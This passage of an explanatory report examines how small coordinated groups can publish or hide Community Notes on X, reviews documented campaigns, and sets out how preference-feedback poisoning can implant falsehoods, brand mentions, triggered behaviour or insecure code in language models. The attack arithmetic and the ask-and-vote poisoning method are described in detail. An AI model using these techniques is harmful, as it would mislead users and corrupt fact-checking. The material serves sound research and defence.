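Nobody else in the simulation reacted to the attack either. On X, a note that passes the tests waits 30 to 60 minutes for more ratings before it is published, and publication then attracts new raters. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* reports that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes that appeared between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their "helpful" status. After publication, raters whose views differed from the writer's became more negative. A fabricated consensus would face the same pressure with less real support, so the attacker might have to keep adding ratings, but a few hours on the day of an election could be long enough for the false note to serve its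 purpose.

In other ways, the simulation probably understates what a skilled attacker could do. It chose the best rating at each step, which doesn't always find the smallest set of ratings that would work. The text model didn't use the post or any linked sources, although they might have improved its predictions. All the added raters had average leniency, which an attacker could also influence. Selvam and colleagues did not estimate how much these improvements would help, so it isn't clear whether they would outweigh the obstacles on the live system.

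There is little independent evidence on this kind of attack. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* simulates bad raters who only vote down helpful notes, so it doesn't help much here. Laprevotte's test is more relevant and more recent. It includes a period after X introduced the Gaussian scorer, whereas the data that Selvam and colleagues used end before then. Laprevotte estimates that under X's existing rules, five established accounts could get 4.0% of their target notes published.

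The 4.0% success rate isn't directly comparable with the 7.0% or 27.2% in the earlier study, because the number of accounts and the choice of notes differ. It suggests that a small group would usually fail if it needed one particular note to appear. A group that tried a hundred misleading notes and needed only one to appear would have much better odds, since about four would succeed at that rate.

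## Can a small group hide an accurate correction?

Hiding an accurate correction is easier for a group than publishing a misleading note. A note needs approval from both sides to be published, so attackers promoting a misleading one have to fake approval from whichever side doesn't support it, whereas disapproval from one side is enough to keep a note hidden. Ten partisans who dislike a note can rate it from their usual accounts, and it doesn't hurt their effort if the algorithm correctly identifies which side they are on.

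The simplified arithmetic from the polling-place examples shows this imbalance. A misleading note that only 20% of raters on each side find helpful scores 0.03. If the attacker adds "helpful" ratings only at +0.5, approval on that side must reach 94% to raise the score to 0.40. The two sides are then 74 percentage points apart, which gives the note a viewpoint score of 0.74, so it fails the viewpoint test and can't be published no matter how many accounts the attacker adds on that side.

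Suppose every rater on both sides finds a note helpful. To make it fail, hostile accounts on one side only have to bring approval there below 50%, which pushes the viewpoint score past 0.5. The helpfulness score is still about 0.58 at that point. With these numbers, one side can block any note if it has enough accounts, but it can get a note through only if roughly a third of the other side already approves.

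### Seven ratings to block a note, eight to remove it

Most notes are less popular than that, so they are easier to hide. Suppose the accurate note about polling places has twenty raters at +0.5 and twenty at −0.5, and 65% of each side find it helpful. Its score is 0.65 − 0.17 = 0.48, and X shows it. Then a group with accounts at −0.5 starts marking it "not helpful".

| | Original forty | Seven more at −0.5 | Eight more at −0.5 |
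|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from raters at +0.5 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| "Helpful" from raters at −0.5 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 27 | 13 of 28 |
| Overall approval | 65% | 55% | 54% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.480 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| Viewpoint score | 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Result | Shown | Still shown | Hidden |

A note needs a score of 0.40 to appear, so seven hostile ratings would have kept this one hidden from the start. Removing it once it is on display takes eight, because a displayed note must in some cases fall below 0.39 before it loses its status, as Selvam and colleagues explain. After the eighth hostile rating, more than half of the raters still find the note helpful, and nobody who liked it has changed their mind.

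The group would gain little from disguising itself. If it spread its accounts across both sides, it would need seven ratings instead of eight to remove the note. Accounts with short histories would work just as well. Goyal, Arora and Goel point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) that regularisation pulls a new rater's viewpoint score towards zero. The algorithm therefore treats newcomers as neutral, and neutral raters have the most influence on a note's helpfulness score. Seven "not helpful" ratings from raters at exactly zero would also bring the polling-place note below 0.39.

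X's penalties make it harder for the note to appear. With them included, a note with forty ratings would need about two-thirds approval on each side. One with 70% approval would score roughly 0.43, and five hostile ratings from one side would lower that to 0.38.

Selvam and colleagues also ran their rating-by-rating attack in reverse on real notes. Many notes that had scored above 0.40 fell below it after a handful of hostile ratings, though the researchers give a percentage only for publishing notes, not for hiding them. An attacker could also exploit the complaints that raters tick, such as unreliable sources. If a note collects many complaints, X raises the score it needs from 0.40 to 0.50. The polling-place note started at 0.48, so enough complaints could hide it even if its score didn't change.

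Ratings made after a note's first verdict generally don't count towards a rater's record, but according to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, they still affect the note. A hostile group can therefore wait until a correction appears and then vote it down with little risk to its members' records. Their records suffer only if they vote early and the note succeeds anyway.

A small group may not have to keep up the effort for the full two weeks until X locks the note's status. Among older notes that had missed only the helpfulness threshold, Laprevotte found that 69% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the third day. A group that keeps a note just below the threshold for those three days can therefore often stop without the note later rising above it.

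### Simulated raters with known motives

Suppression is hard to measure on X itself because nobody knows which hidden notes deserved to appear or which raters were sincere. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues avoided this problem by running X's published code on simulated notes and raters.

Each simulated note has a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, and each rater has a true leniency and a true viewpoint. To generate a rating, the simulation combines these numbers as the algorithm's formula does and adds some randomness. In the main experiments, 10,750 raters gave about 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes. The researchers matched the uneven spread of ratings across notes and raters to X's data and adjusted the model until about 60% of ratings were "helpful", as on X.

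They then compared the notes the algorithm published with those it should have published. A note counts as truly helpful if its built-in values pass X's two thresholds. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that stay hidden, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that are truly unhelpful. If 100 notes are truly helpful and the algorithm publishes 60 of them along with 20 unhelpful ones, the suppression rate is 40% and the pollution rate is 25%. The simulation contains no facts about the world, so it can't measure whether a note is accurate.

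| Simulated raters | Suppression rate | Pollution rate |
|---|---|---|
| All honest, and everyone rates every note | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| All honest, with a realistic number of ratings | About 30–40% | About 30–40% |
| About 12% bad, uncoordinated | 100% | 100% |
| About 20% bad, coordinated | 100% of targeted notes | Above the level for other notes |
| About 25% bad, coordinated | 100% of targeted notes | 100% of targeted notes |

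The second row may be the most surprising, since roughly a third of the good notes stay hidden without any attack. This is probably partly because many notes get few ratings, and X's penalties then keep their scores low. The suppression rate passed 80% when honest raters differed widely in leniency. Sincere disagreement can also keep notes on divisive subjects hidden, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*.

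The uncoordinated bad raters never communicate with each other. Each one marks down any note that is truly helpful enough to publish and rates everything else honestly. The system collapsed when about 12% of raters did this every time. When they did it only about 70% of the time, collapsing the system took more than 20% of raters.

The pollution rate was 100% because the helpful notes disappeared, leaving only the few unhelpful ones that would have appeared anyway. The share of unhelpful notes that were published hardly changed, so these raters would be much less useful for publishing a particular lie than for hiding an accurate correction.

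The polling-place note helps show why one rater in eight can do so much damage. With 65% approval on both sides, its score falls below the 0.40 threshold once slightly more than 12% of its raters reject it regardless of merit. The match with the simulation is partly luck, because the simulated notes vary and the example ignores regularisation. But a small share of raters who will never approve of a note can sink it if it clears the threshold by only 0.08.

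Coordinated bad raters mark down helpful notes only if the notes lean towards one side, which would suit a party that wants no corrections on its own politicians' posts. Suppression of the targeted notes began to rise when about 5% of raters took part and was complete at about 20% of raters. By then, the algorithm published around 1% of all notes on the targeted side, down from 20%, while notes on the other side did as well as before.

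This selective attack needed more people than the indiscriminate one, probably because raters who are hostile to only one side look like ordinary partisans, so the algorithm attributes some of their disapproval to viewpoint. When honest raters were polarised, or rated mostly one side's notes, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. When polarisation and one-sided rating were lowest, it took 19%.

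### Why the reputation filter fails

X is supposed to catch bad raters by removing people whose ratings often differ from the final results. In the simulations, this filter removed almost all the bad raters while they were rare. It stopped working when they reached around 12% of raters in the uncoordinated case, because it compares each rater with results that the bad raters helped produce.

Suppose a saboteur has rated thirty notes, half of them good, and marked all thirty "not helpful". If every note receives the verdict it deserves, the saboteur is right about 15 of 30, or 50%, which is below the required 66%. But if there are enough saboteurs to stop 11 of the good notes from getting any verdict, 11 of this saboteur's 15 wrong ratings no longer count. Without changing a single rating, the saboteur is now right about 15 of 19, or 79%, and keeps their influence.

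The coordinated attack exposed another problem. Even when the filter removed many of the bad raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

Truong and colleagues' supplementary results cast doubt on their claim that the algorithm is vulnerable because this filter breaks down. When they switched the filter off, the error rates stayed largely the same. A few bad raters did little harm even with the filter off, and a large group did harm whether it was on or off. The more basic problem seems to be the helpfulness score itself. Goyal and colleagues observe that, once the core model has accounted for viewpoint and leniency, a careless or hostile rating changes a note's score as much as a careful one.

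### How closely do the simulations resemble X?

In one respect, the simulated raters should be easier for X's algorithm to model than real people. They follow the algorithm's own formula and disagree along a single dimension, while real raters are divided by religion and class as well as by party. If the algorithm performs poorly with the simulated raters, it is unlikely to do better with real ones.

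In other respects, they favor the attacker. The bad raters always know which notes are truly helpful, while a real group would sometimes waste effort on notes that were going to fail anyway. The published method includes X's two thresholds and the reputation filter, but it describes no test of X's search for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. That search might well catch a group this active.

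X's extra conditions for publishing, such as the minimum number of "helpful" ratings from each side, would not have helped. As Selvam and colleagues describe them, these conditions can stop a note from appearing but can't rescue one that hostile ratings have pushed down. Like the old 84% threshold, they make false notes harder to publish but also make true notes easier to hide.

Even 5% of raters is a lot of people. Goyal and colleagues counted 412,381 raters who made more than ten ratings in the six months before the 2024 American election, so 5% would be about 20,600 accounts and 20% about 82,500. At $3 a month per account, six months of phone service for the smaller group would cost roughly $370,000. A government could afford that, but it would also have to get all those accounts through X's gradual admission process without anyone noticing.

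Hiding a single note does not require 20,600 accounts, however. Truong and colleagues assigned notes to raters at random, which spread the bad raters thinly across the platform. On X, people choose what to rate, so a small group can concentrate on one note. The eight accounts in the polling-place example are a negligible share of all raters but 17% of the 48 who rated that note. The simulations therefore show what it would take to suppress one side's corrections across the platform, but overstate what it would take to suppress a single correction.

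Some evidence from real notes supports the same conclusion. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* also compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared. On average, the number of ratings rose by 39% after publication, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. People who usually disagreed with the note's writer gave only 7.9% of the ratings in that period. Rescoring the notes without these people's later ratings raised scores most for the notes that had disappeared.

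Some gain was to be expected, because removing a note's most likely critics tends to raise its score. But weak sourcing doesn't seem to explain the criticism, since these raters also became more negative about notes that cited high-quality websites. The data cannot show whether the raters were acting together. However, at least one note lost its helpful status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to vote it down, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors*.

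### Ten raters and 4,587 notes

Truong and colleagues gave their bad raters the same typical level of activity as everyone else, but in practice some people rate far more than others. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined all 184 million ratings that X had published up to December 2025, from about 1.3 million raters. About 20% of the raters had given 80% of the ratings. This imbalance grew in the first two years and has been fairly steady since. Writing is concentrated too. The most active 10% of contributors wrote 58% of notes, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025).

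The most active raters also tend to return to the same targets. For part of the data, Nudo and colleagues knew whether a post's author was a Democrat or a Republican. Their model suggests that even very active raters eventually settle on notes about posts by roughly 430 of these people, compared with 970 if the same ratings had been spread at random. The most active tenth were more polarised than other raters, and leaned more towards defending Republicans' posts and supporting notes on Democrats' posts. This is a rough measure of bias, because someone who rated notes only on accuracy would still appear partisan if one party's posts attracted better notes.

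The researchers then deleted every rating by the ten most active raters, unlocked the older notes so that their status could change, and ran X's code again. About 3% of the notes that had been visible to the public (4,587 of 152,565) no longer were. Another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status.

They repeated this with larger groups, up to the 10,000 most active raters, who are still only about 0.8% of all raters (the paper's figure of 0.007% is a hundred times too small). Of the notes rated "not helpful" in either the original results or the new ones, the share with that rating in both fell to 69%.

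Nudo and colleagues found that 3% of visible notes depended on ten people, but they did not compare this result with the effect of deleting an equal number of ratings at random. Deleting the most active raters also deletes a great many ratings, and any note near 0.40 may fail when it loses some of its support. Without that comparison, it isn't possible to say how much of the change comes from who these raters are and how much from the number of ratings they supply.

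The experiment also differs from an attack because the researchers made the 4,587 notes disappear by removing ratings, whereas a hostile group would add them. The hyperactive raters had presumably been helping many of these notes appear, so on this evidence they could just as well be the system's most valuable volunteers as its censors. Nudo and colleagues did not look for signs that the ten had coordinated or shared an owner, and a retired person who rates notes all day would produce the same result as a paid operator.

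The findings are therefore better evidence of fragility than of manipulation. This fragility still matters to an attacker, because a group of very active accounts could be much smaller than the simulation percentages suggest. In the election data that Goyal and colleagues used, 14,935 people had each given at least 500 ratings. Fewer than 11,000 of them, or under 3% of all raters, could supply 12% of the ratings. Truong and colleagues did not test the share of ratings separately from the share of people. If the share of ratings is what matters, about 11,000 very active bad raters might cause a breakdown without coordinating, instead of nearly 50,000 typical ones.

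## What coordinated campaigns have been documented?

The campaigns that journalists and platforms have documented are much smaller than the simulated ones, and the evidence for them is less clear. To prove manipulation, an investigator would need to show that people coordinated their feedback, show that this feedback changed the result, and identify who organised it. Each case in the table lacks sufficient evidence for at least one of these.

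| Case | Did people coordinate? | Did the result change because of it? | Who organised it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British election, 2024 | Very probably | Probably, for some notes | Unknown |
| Telegram appeals, 2025 | Public appeals, response unknown | Possibly, for one note | Two named channels |
| Harris campaign server, 2024 | Probably | No good evidence | Party staff, according to leaked messages |
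| Notes on Russian propaganda, 2025 | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| False reports on Facebook, 2018 | Not shown | Unknown | Unknown |
| "Not spam" reports to Gmail, 2017–18 | Yes, according to Google | Unknown | Spammers |

### Five accounts and 84 posts

The strongest case comes from the British general election of July 2024. Indicator found five accounts that tried to keep notes off 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The five voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which contributors use to argue that a post isn't misleading.

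The five accounts were more likely coordinated than independent, because they sometimes posted exactly the same text and two of them were active almost exclusively during the election. Five loyal Conservatives could each have voted this way independently, and one contributor might have copied another's wording, but coordination better explains the whole pattern. The accounts could have belonged to five people or to one person.

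The effect is harder to establish. Indicator found that these posts lost more of their visible notes than usual, and concluded that even a small group can be fairly effective. Five hostile ratings can remove a note from view if it has only forty ratings and a narrow margin. But the published notes in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* averaged 183 ratings each. For a note with that many ratings, split evenly between the two sides and 65% favourable, five hostile ratings from one side lower the score by only about 0.02.

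The five accounts could therefore have decided some close cases, especially in the first hours, when a note has few ratings. They probably needed help from ordinary Conservative supporters to remove the others. The same study also found that notes are more likely to disappear from political posts and from posts by influential accounts, and a prime minister's posts fall into both groups. The fairest comparison would be with notes on other party leaders' posts during the campaign.

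Indicator also cites the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, but 5% to 20% of the raters in those simulations were bad, a far larger share than five accounts on X.

Indicator acknowledges that the group's arguments were sometimes correct and that it failed to remove some notes. "No Note Needed" is also a normal part of the system. Ilma Hasan of the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts describes a post falsely alleging that Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, was investigating Channel 4 News. Some contributors wrote that the post had tagged an account that wasn't Ofcom's, others that there was no investigation, and others that the post needed no note. X showed no note, which could easily have resulted from ordinary disagreement.

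Indicator could not find out who ran the accounts, and X and the two main parties did not answer its questions before publication. The Conservatives benefited, but this is weak evidence that they were responsible. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) warns against this inference, based on experience at Google, where attackers sometimes gave fake approval to innocent people's content to get those people punished. A supporter could also have run the accounts without telling the party.

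### Appeals to followers

Organisers on Telegram were open about their aims. Reporters at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism searched the messaging app for phrases such as "please rate this community note". *Get Noted*, their 2025 article in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a channel called Shadow of Ezra, which has more than 160,000 subscribers and an X account of the same name.

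In March 2025, the X account claimed that former First Lady Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a recorded phone call. The same day, someone proposed a note refuting the claim, and it earned "helpful" status about three hours later. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful". About 24 hours later, the note had returned to "Needs More Ratings" status, where the public couldn't see it.

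If the note was as vulnerable as the one about polling places, eight hostile ratings would have been enough, or one for every 20,000 subscribers. But only contributors X has admitted can rate notes, and the Tow Center did not establish how many subscribers were contributors or how many of them acted on the request.

The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because notes often attract hostile ratings once they appear, whether or not anyone asks for them. The Tow Center found at least twenty other appeals by Shadow of Ezra and a second channel, The General, but didn't report what happened to the notes they targeted. If all 21 notes had been on display, about six would have disappeared at the usual rate of 30%, so one disappearance is weak evidence, although the organiser's intention was clear. X's public data might settle the question by showing whether "not helpful"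 ratings surged just after each appeal.

People have also asked for votes in favour of misleading notes. The New Arab's *X ‘Community notes’ used in attempts to discredit coverage of Israeli crimes* describes users who, after the attacks of 7 October 2023, wrote notes falsely calling images of dead Israeli victims fake, then asked others to rate the notes "helpful". The New Arab doesn't say how many people responded or whether any of the notes were published. This is harder than what Shadow of Ezra attempted, because the note also needs approval from the other side.

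Some appeals come from people who think they are the victims of manipulation. The Mooknayak's *The Dark Side of X's Fact-Checking* accuses a coordinated right-wing group of putting abusive notes on posts by Indian ministers and social justice activists. It shows abusive notes but no evidence that their writers or raters worked together. It also says a note needs 500 to 600 ratings, while X's own team estimates about ten. The article then tells people who receive such notes to get their networks to rate them "unhelpful", the same tactic Shadow of Ezra used.

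### The Harris campaign's chat server

Shortly before the 2024 American election, the conservative outlet The Federalist accused Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of organising volunteers to manipulate Community Notes. The title of its article, *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’*, comes from a message by one user of the campaign's server on Discord, a group chat platform. More seriously, the article reported that a Democratic National Committee employee had urged volunteers to vote down a note on a post by the campaign's official account.

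The server reportedly had a channel just for Community Notes, where paid staff wrote notes on Republican posts and asked volunteers to approve them. It also had a training module on how to quickly build a good rating record and qualify to write notes. If the screenshots are genuine, this was more organised than a single angry message.

The leaked messages are probably authentic. The Daily Dot's *Harris-Walz Discord locked down after user leaks chats* confirms that the campaign ran the server and that it stopped accepting new members after the story came out. "Reddit Lies", who wrote the story, said that the campaign had also banned him and that he was releasing an archive of the messages. The campaign had not commented publicly. But The Daily Dot based its description of the downvoting request on the published material, so it isn't an independent source for what the staff member wrote.

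The two outlets disagree about whether the note was right. The note said the campaign had taken a remark by Donald Trump about his opponents out of context. According to The Daily Dot, the supposed context came from a different speech in a different city. The volunteers may therefore have been voting down an inaccurate note. Their voting would still be coordinated, but it would be a poor example of suppressing the truth.

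There is little evidence that the campaign changed what people saw. The Daily Dot took the absence of a note on the clip as a sign that enough people had voted it down, and The Federalist suggested that downvoting explained why so few of the campaign's misleading posts had notes. But more than nine in ten notes never appear, so these could be missing without coordinated downvoting. The Federalist also calls the attempts "largely ineffective" and mentions a volunteer who complained at length about X's protections against bias. This admission is fairly credible because The Federalist is very hostile to Harris and had a strong reason to exaggerate the effect.

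X could have checked more thoroughly, since it knows which accounts rated the note and when. The Blaze, another conservative outlet, reported that Elon Musk, X's owner and a Trump supporter, had said the company was looking into the claims.

Of these cases, the Harris server shows in the most detail how contributors coordinate in a group chat. It became known because anyone with a Discord account could join, and a hostile visitor copied the messages. A dozen colleagues in a private chat could make the same requests with much less risk of a leak.

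### Are governments involved?

In February 2025, Elon Musk wrote that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025). He gave no evidence. The accusation followed notes that contradicted a claim he had repeated, that only 4% of Ukrainians approved of President Volodymyr Zelensky, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025). Several surveys put the figure above 50%.

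The same article found that at least five of Musk's own posts received notes in about a week, and only two of those notes were still visible when it was published. Notes on influential accounts' posts often disappear without any interference, so a claim that Musk interfered with these would be no better supported than his own claim about governments.

ActiveFence found signs of a possible campaign, but its figures are not enough to confirm one. The company examined 2,018 posts promoting Pravda, a network of propaganda sites linked to a Russian state influence operation. Of these, 156 had notes. Pravda's content was supported by 12% of the notes, and 58% of those supportive notes showed signs of coordination or deception, which works out to about 19 supportive notes and 11 suspicious ones.

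Even the 11 may be too many. ActiveFence treated the text "NNN" as one warning sign because it took it for a placeholder left over from a template, but in the notes Hasan examined, "NNN" meant "no note needed". Other signs, such as nearly identical text in several notes, are more convincing. But ActiveFence did not trace any of the notes to the Russian state, and a sincere admirer of Pravda's articles could have written some of them.

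Governments can also try to remove notes openly. In 2026 The Wire, citing the Hindustan Times, reported on proposed Indian rules that would let the government request the removal of notes that correct official claims. A government with this power would have less need to rate notes covertly through accounts it controls, though its requests would be easier to trace.

### Earlier cases at Facebook and Google

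Platforms had trouble with dishonest feedback well before Community Notes. In 2018, Facebook users could report a post as false news, but reports alone did not trigger a fact-check because some might only express disagreement. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) explains that a classifier combined the reports with other clues, such as disbelieving comments, to predict how likely a professional fact-checker was to call the post false. Facebook used this prediction to decide what to send to fact-checkers.

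Two months later, the Washington Post revealed, in a story republished by the South China Morning Post, that Facebook was also scoring the people who reported posts. Facebook told AFP that it was "just plain wrong" to call this an overall reputation score, but AFP's *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018) confirms that users received a score between zero and one for how reliably they reported false posts. The score of someone who kept reporting accurate stories as false would move towards zero. Facebook used the score as one of many signals to decide which reported posts fact-checkers should see first.

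Facebook evidently thought false reports were a big enough problem to build a defence against them, but it gave no figures and didn't describe a particular campaign.

The damage was probably limited. False reports could waste fact-checkers' time, but professionals still decided whether a story was true. Facebook could also compare each user's reports with those verdicts, so dishonest users couldn't improve their scores by outnumbering honest ones, as the bad raters did in the Community Notes simulations.

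Attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer case of feedback poisoning. The filter doesn't check facts, but it too learns from what users mark as good or bad. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

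This is a first-hand account from the company under attack, and the spammers' motive is obvious, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts made the filter worse. The post also describes how users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to push it down the app stores' rankings.

### How common is manipulation?

These cases are not enough to answer that question, partly because their organisers' carelessness exposed them. Shadow of Ezra published its requests, the British accounts reused the same text, and the Harris campaign let strangers into its server. A group that planned in private and varied its wording would be much harder to find, so the known cases are probably clumsier than average. A campaign that succeeded completely might look like an ordinary note that never got enough support.

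Counting the notes that disappear wouldn't reveal hidden campaigns. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found 13,202 such notes, far more than anyone has connected to a campaign. They were more common on health and political posts, which are likely targets for manipulation but also subjects on which people sincerely disagree. Notes also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones. Organised Democrats could have caused this, but so could weaker notes or a larger number of Democratic raters acting independently.

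A false claim can also escape correction without any sign of a coordinated campaign to protect it. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a post alleging election fraud that received 4.6 million views. People and AI programs submitted more than 50 notes explaining that it was false. The notes had plenty of ratings, but X published none of them, which DiResta attributes to disagreement along party lines.

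## What happens when user feedback trains the AI that checks facts?

Shadow of Ezra's subscribers could at most change the status of the notes they voted on. The spammers who attacked Gmail hoped to change what the filter learned, which would have had a more lasting effect. People who want to mislead an AI fact-checker have a similar opportunity. Users now ask chatbots whether claims are true, AI programs write more than half of the notes X displays, and user feedback can help train both.

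### From an upvote to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the city closed half of its polling places. The language model calculates how likely each possible continuation is and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Nine times out of ten, it might correctly say that the city closed three, and the tenth time that it closed half. The user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company stores the question, the answer and the vote.

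User votes don't change the model until the company next trains it. A program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to give each answer, in many small steps. These steps make upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier version.

The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adds a step in between. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, describe a typical version. People compare two answers to the same question, and a separate "reward model" learns to score answers so that the scores match people's choices:

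probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes 32 answers to each question and trains on the one that the reward model scores highest. Because the reward model can score any answer, people's votes also affect answers that nobody has rated.

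Newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single votes, like the thumbs on a chatbot. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, mainly used KTO, which tries to make this quantity as small as possible for each vote:

1 − S(0.1 × vote × (change − drift))

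The vote is +1 or −1. "Change" is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, "drift" measures how far the model as a whole has moved, and S converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity is 0.50 before training. If training doubles the probability of an upvoted answer and the rest of the model doesn't change, the quantity falls to 0.48. Doubling the probability of a downvoted answer raises it to 0.52, so training discourages that.

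Hillel and colleagues give three reasons why many people thought training on user feedback was fairly safe. First, one person's votes should have little effect among everyone else's. Second, earlier research suggested that preference training mostly changes a model's tone, style and willingness to answer, not its factual knowledge. Third, users can't write the answers they vote on, so anyone who wants to reward a falsehood first has to get the model to produce it.

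### When attackers could write the examples

Two studies that first appeared in 2024 looked at attackers without that last restriction. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Pfizer, Shell or "refugees", in a positive or negative tone. They did this by adding invented comparisons to two public datasets, one of which took its preferences from Reddit votes. The additions were 1% to 5% of the data, and the attack worked in 18 of 24 cases.

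The attack sometimes worked too well to stay hidden. In ten of the twelve cases where the attacker wanted praise, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with the target. Users would soon notice a chatbot that recommended Shell in answers to unrelated questions.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made their attack harder to notice by training the model to mention the name only after a particular phrase. When they altered 3% of the data, the increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point to 82 points across the 22 models they tested. Larger models were not reliably safer. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model was more than twice as vulnerable as the 7-billion one, while for Llama-2 the smaller model was much more vulnerable.

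An ordinary chatbot user can't insert finished examples into the training data, so we can't infer much from either result about what someone could do with only a thumbs-up button.

### When attackers can only ask and vote

In the attack that Hillel and colleagues designed, the attacker asks questions and votes on the answers, like any other user, and the model writes every answer. The attacker sets up a conversation in which the model gives the false answer about half the time, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones.

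It helps the attacker if the model gives the false answer about half the time, because the attacker can't upvote an answer the model never gives, and an upvote can't do much to raise the probability of one it always gives. To get near that rate, the attacker can ask the model to choose at random between two answers. When the researchers tried this, GPT-5 gave the false one 43% of the time, and two smaller models did so 47% and 68% of the time.

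The attacker has to supply both answers in the question, so they have more or less written the training example themselves. The rule that only the model writes answers therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

Hillel and colleagues assembled the questions, answers and votes themselves and used them to train two open models with 7 billion parameters each, rather than a commercial chatbot. Their main results come from Zephyr-7B, one of the two. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard dataset, 200 (10%) came from the attacker and 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

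The attacker had three kinds of goal. One was to train the model to treat invented animals as real, including one called a "wag". Another was to spread false financial news, such as a claim that the S&P 500 share index had just fallen 9% in a day. The last was to make the model write code that skips a security check. After training, the researchers asked the model plain questions without the attacker's set-up.

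| Attacker's goal | False or insecure option chosen in multiple-choice tests | False or insecure content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Rose from 5% to 65% | Little effect |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals, trained with DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |

The multiple-choice results are the strongest evidence that votes can change what a model treats as true. Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only such scores would not notice anything wrong.

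These results are also a little less dramatic than they look. Each question about the animals had two options, so guessing would give the false one half the time. In a simpler version of the attack, which left out the plain question that the test later asked, the false option reached 51%. The model had gone from confidently rejecting the animal to answering at roughly chance. At 65% it favoured the false option, but not by much.

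The financial news result is more convincing because 80.7% is well above chance. But the model already chose the false news 34% of the time before the attack, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to small models' tendency to make things up when a financial question is ambiguous.

### Choosing a falsehood is easier than writing one

The attack mostly failed when the model had to write an answer, as a fact-checker usually does. The researchers tried datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% from the attacker. When they asked open-ended questions about the animals or the financial news, the model went back to what it had said before the attack.

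The attacker had to supply half of a 10,000-example dataset to get false content into 16% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this result preliminary and expect that more votes would raise the figure. They may be right, but one result is limited evidence for that. A company should also be able to notice that half of its feedback is about a single subject, wags.

Preference training can teach a model to write falsehoods. When the researchers put 200 finished examples directly into the data, with no set-up around them, the model repeated the falsehoods in 93% of open-ended answers. The attack seems to fail when the falsehoods have to transfer from the attacker's artificial conversation to an ordinary question.

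Part of the gap may also come from the training settings. For the open-ended tests, the researchers made each adjustment to the model a fifth as large and went through the data three times instead of once, because the model might otherwise have broken down. The model may have learned less as a result.

The insecure code is the exception: the votes affected 60% of open-ended answers at the standard 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. Teaching it that an unheard-of animal exists meant overriding what it would otherwise have said. This suggests that an attacker would find it easier to change a fact-checking model's usual behavior, such as which sources it cites, than to implant a new claim about polling places.

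The attack was also much weaker when the researchers switched to DPO. The model chose the false option 11% of the time and wrote false content in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects "comparable" to those under KTO and conclude that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the training method. Their numbers don't really support this. The 11% may be a total or an increase over the original 5%, but even an increase would bring the total to only 16%, compared with 65% under KTO. Some effect seems to remain under DPO, but the choice of method apparently matters a great deal.

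### Why a hundred votes can survive among ten thousand

The strongest challenge to the idea of dilution comes from the multiple-choice test on financial news, where Hillel and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and ordinary examples separately. A hundred poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed these with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, although the attacker had supplied about 1% of the data.

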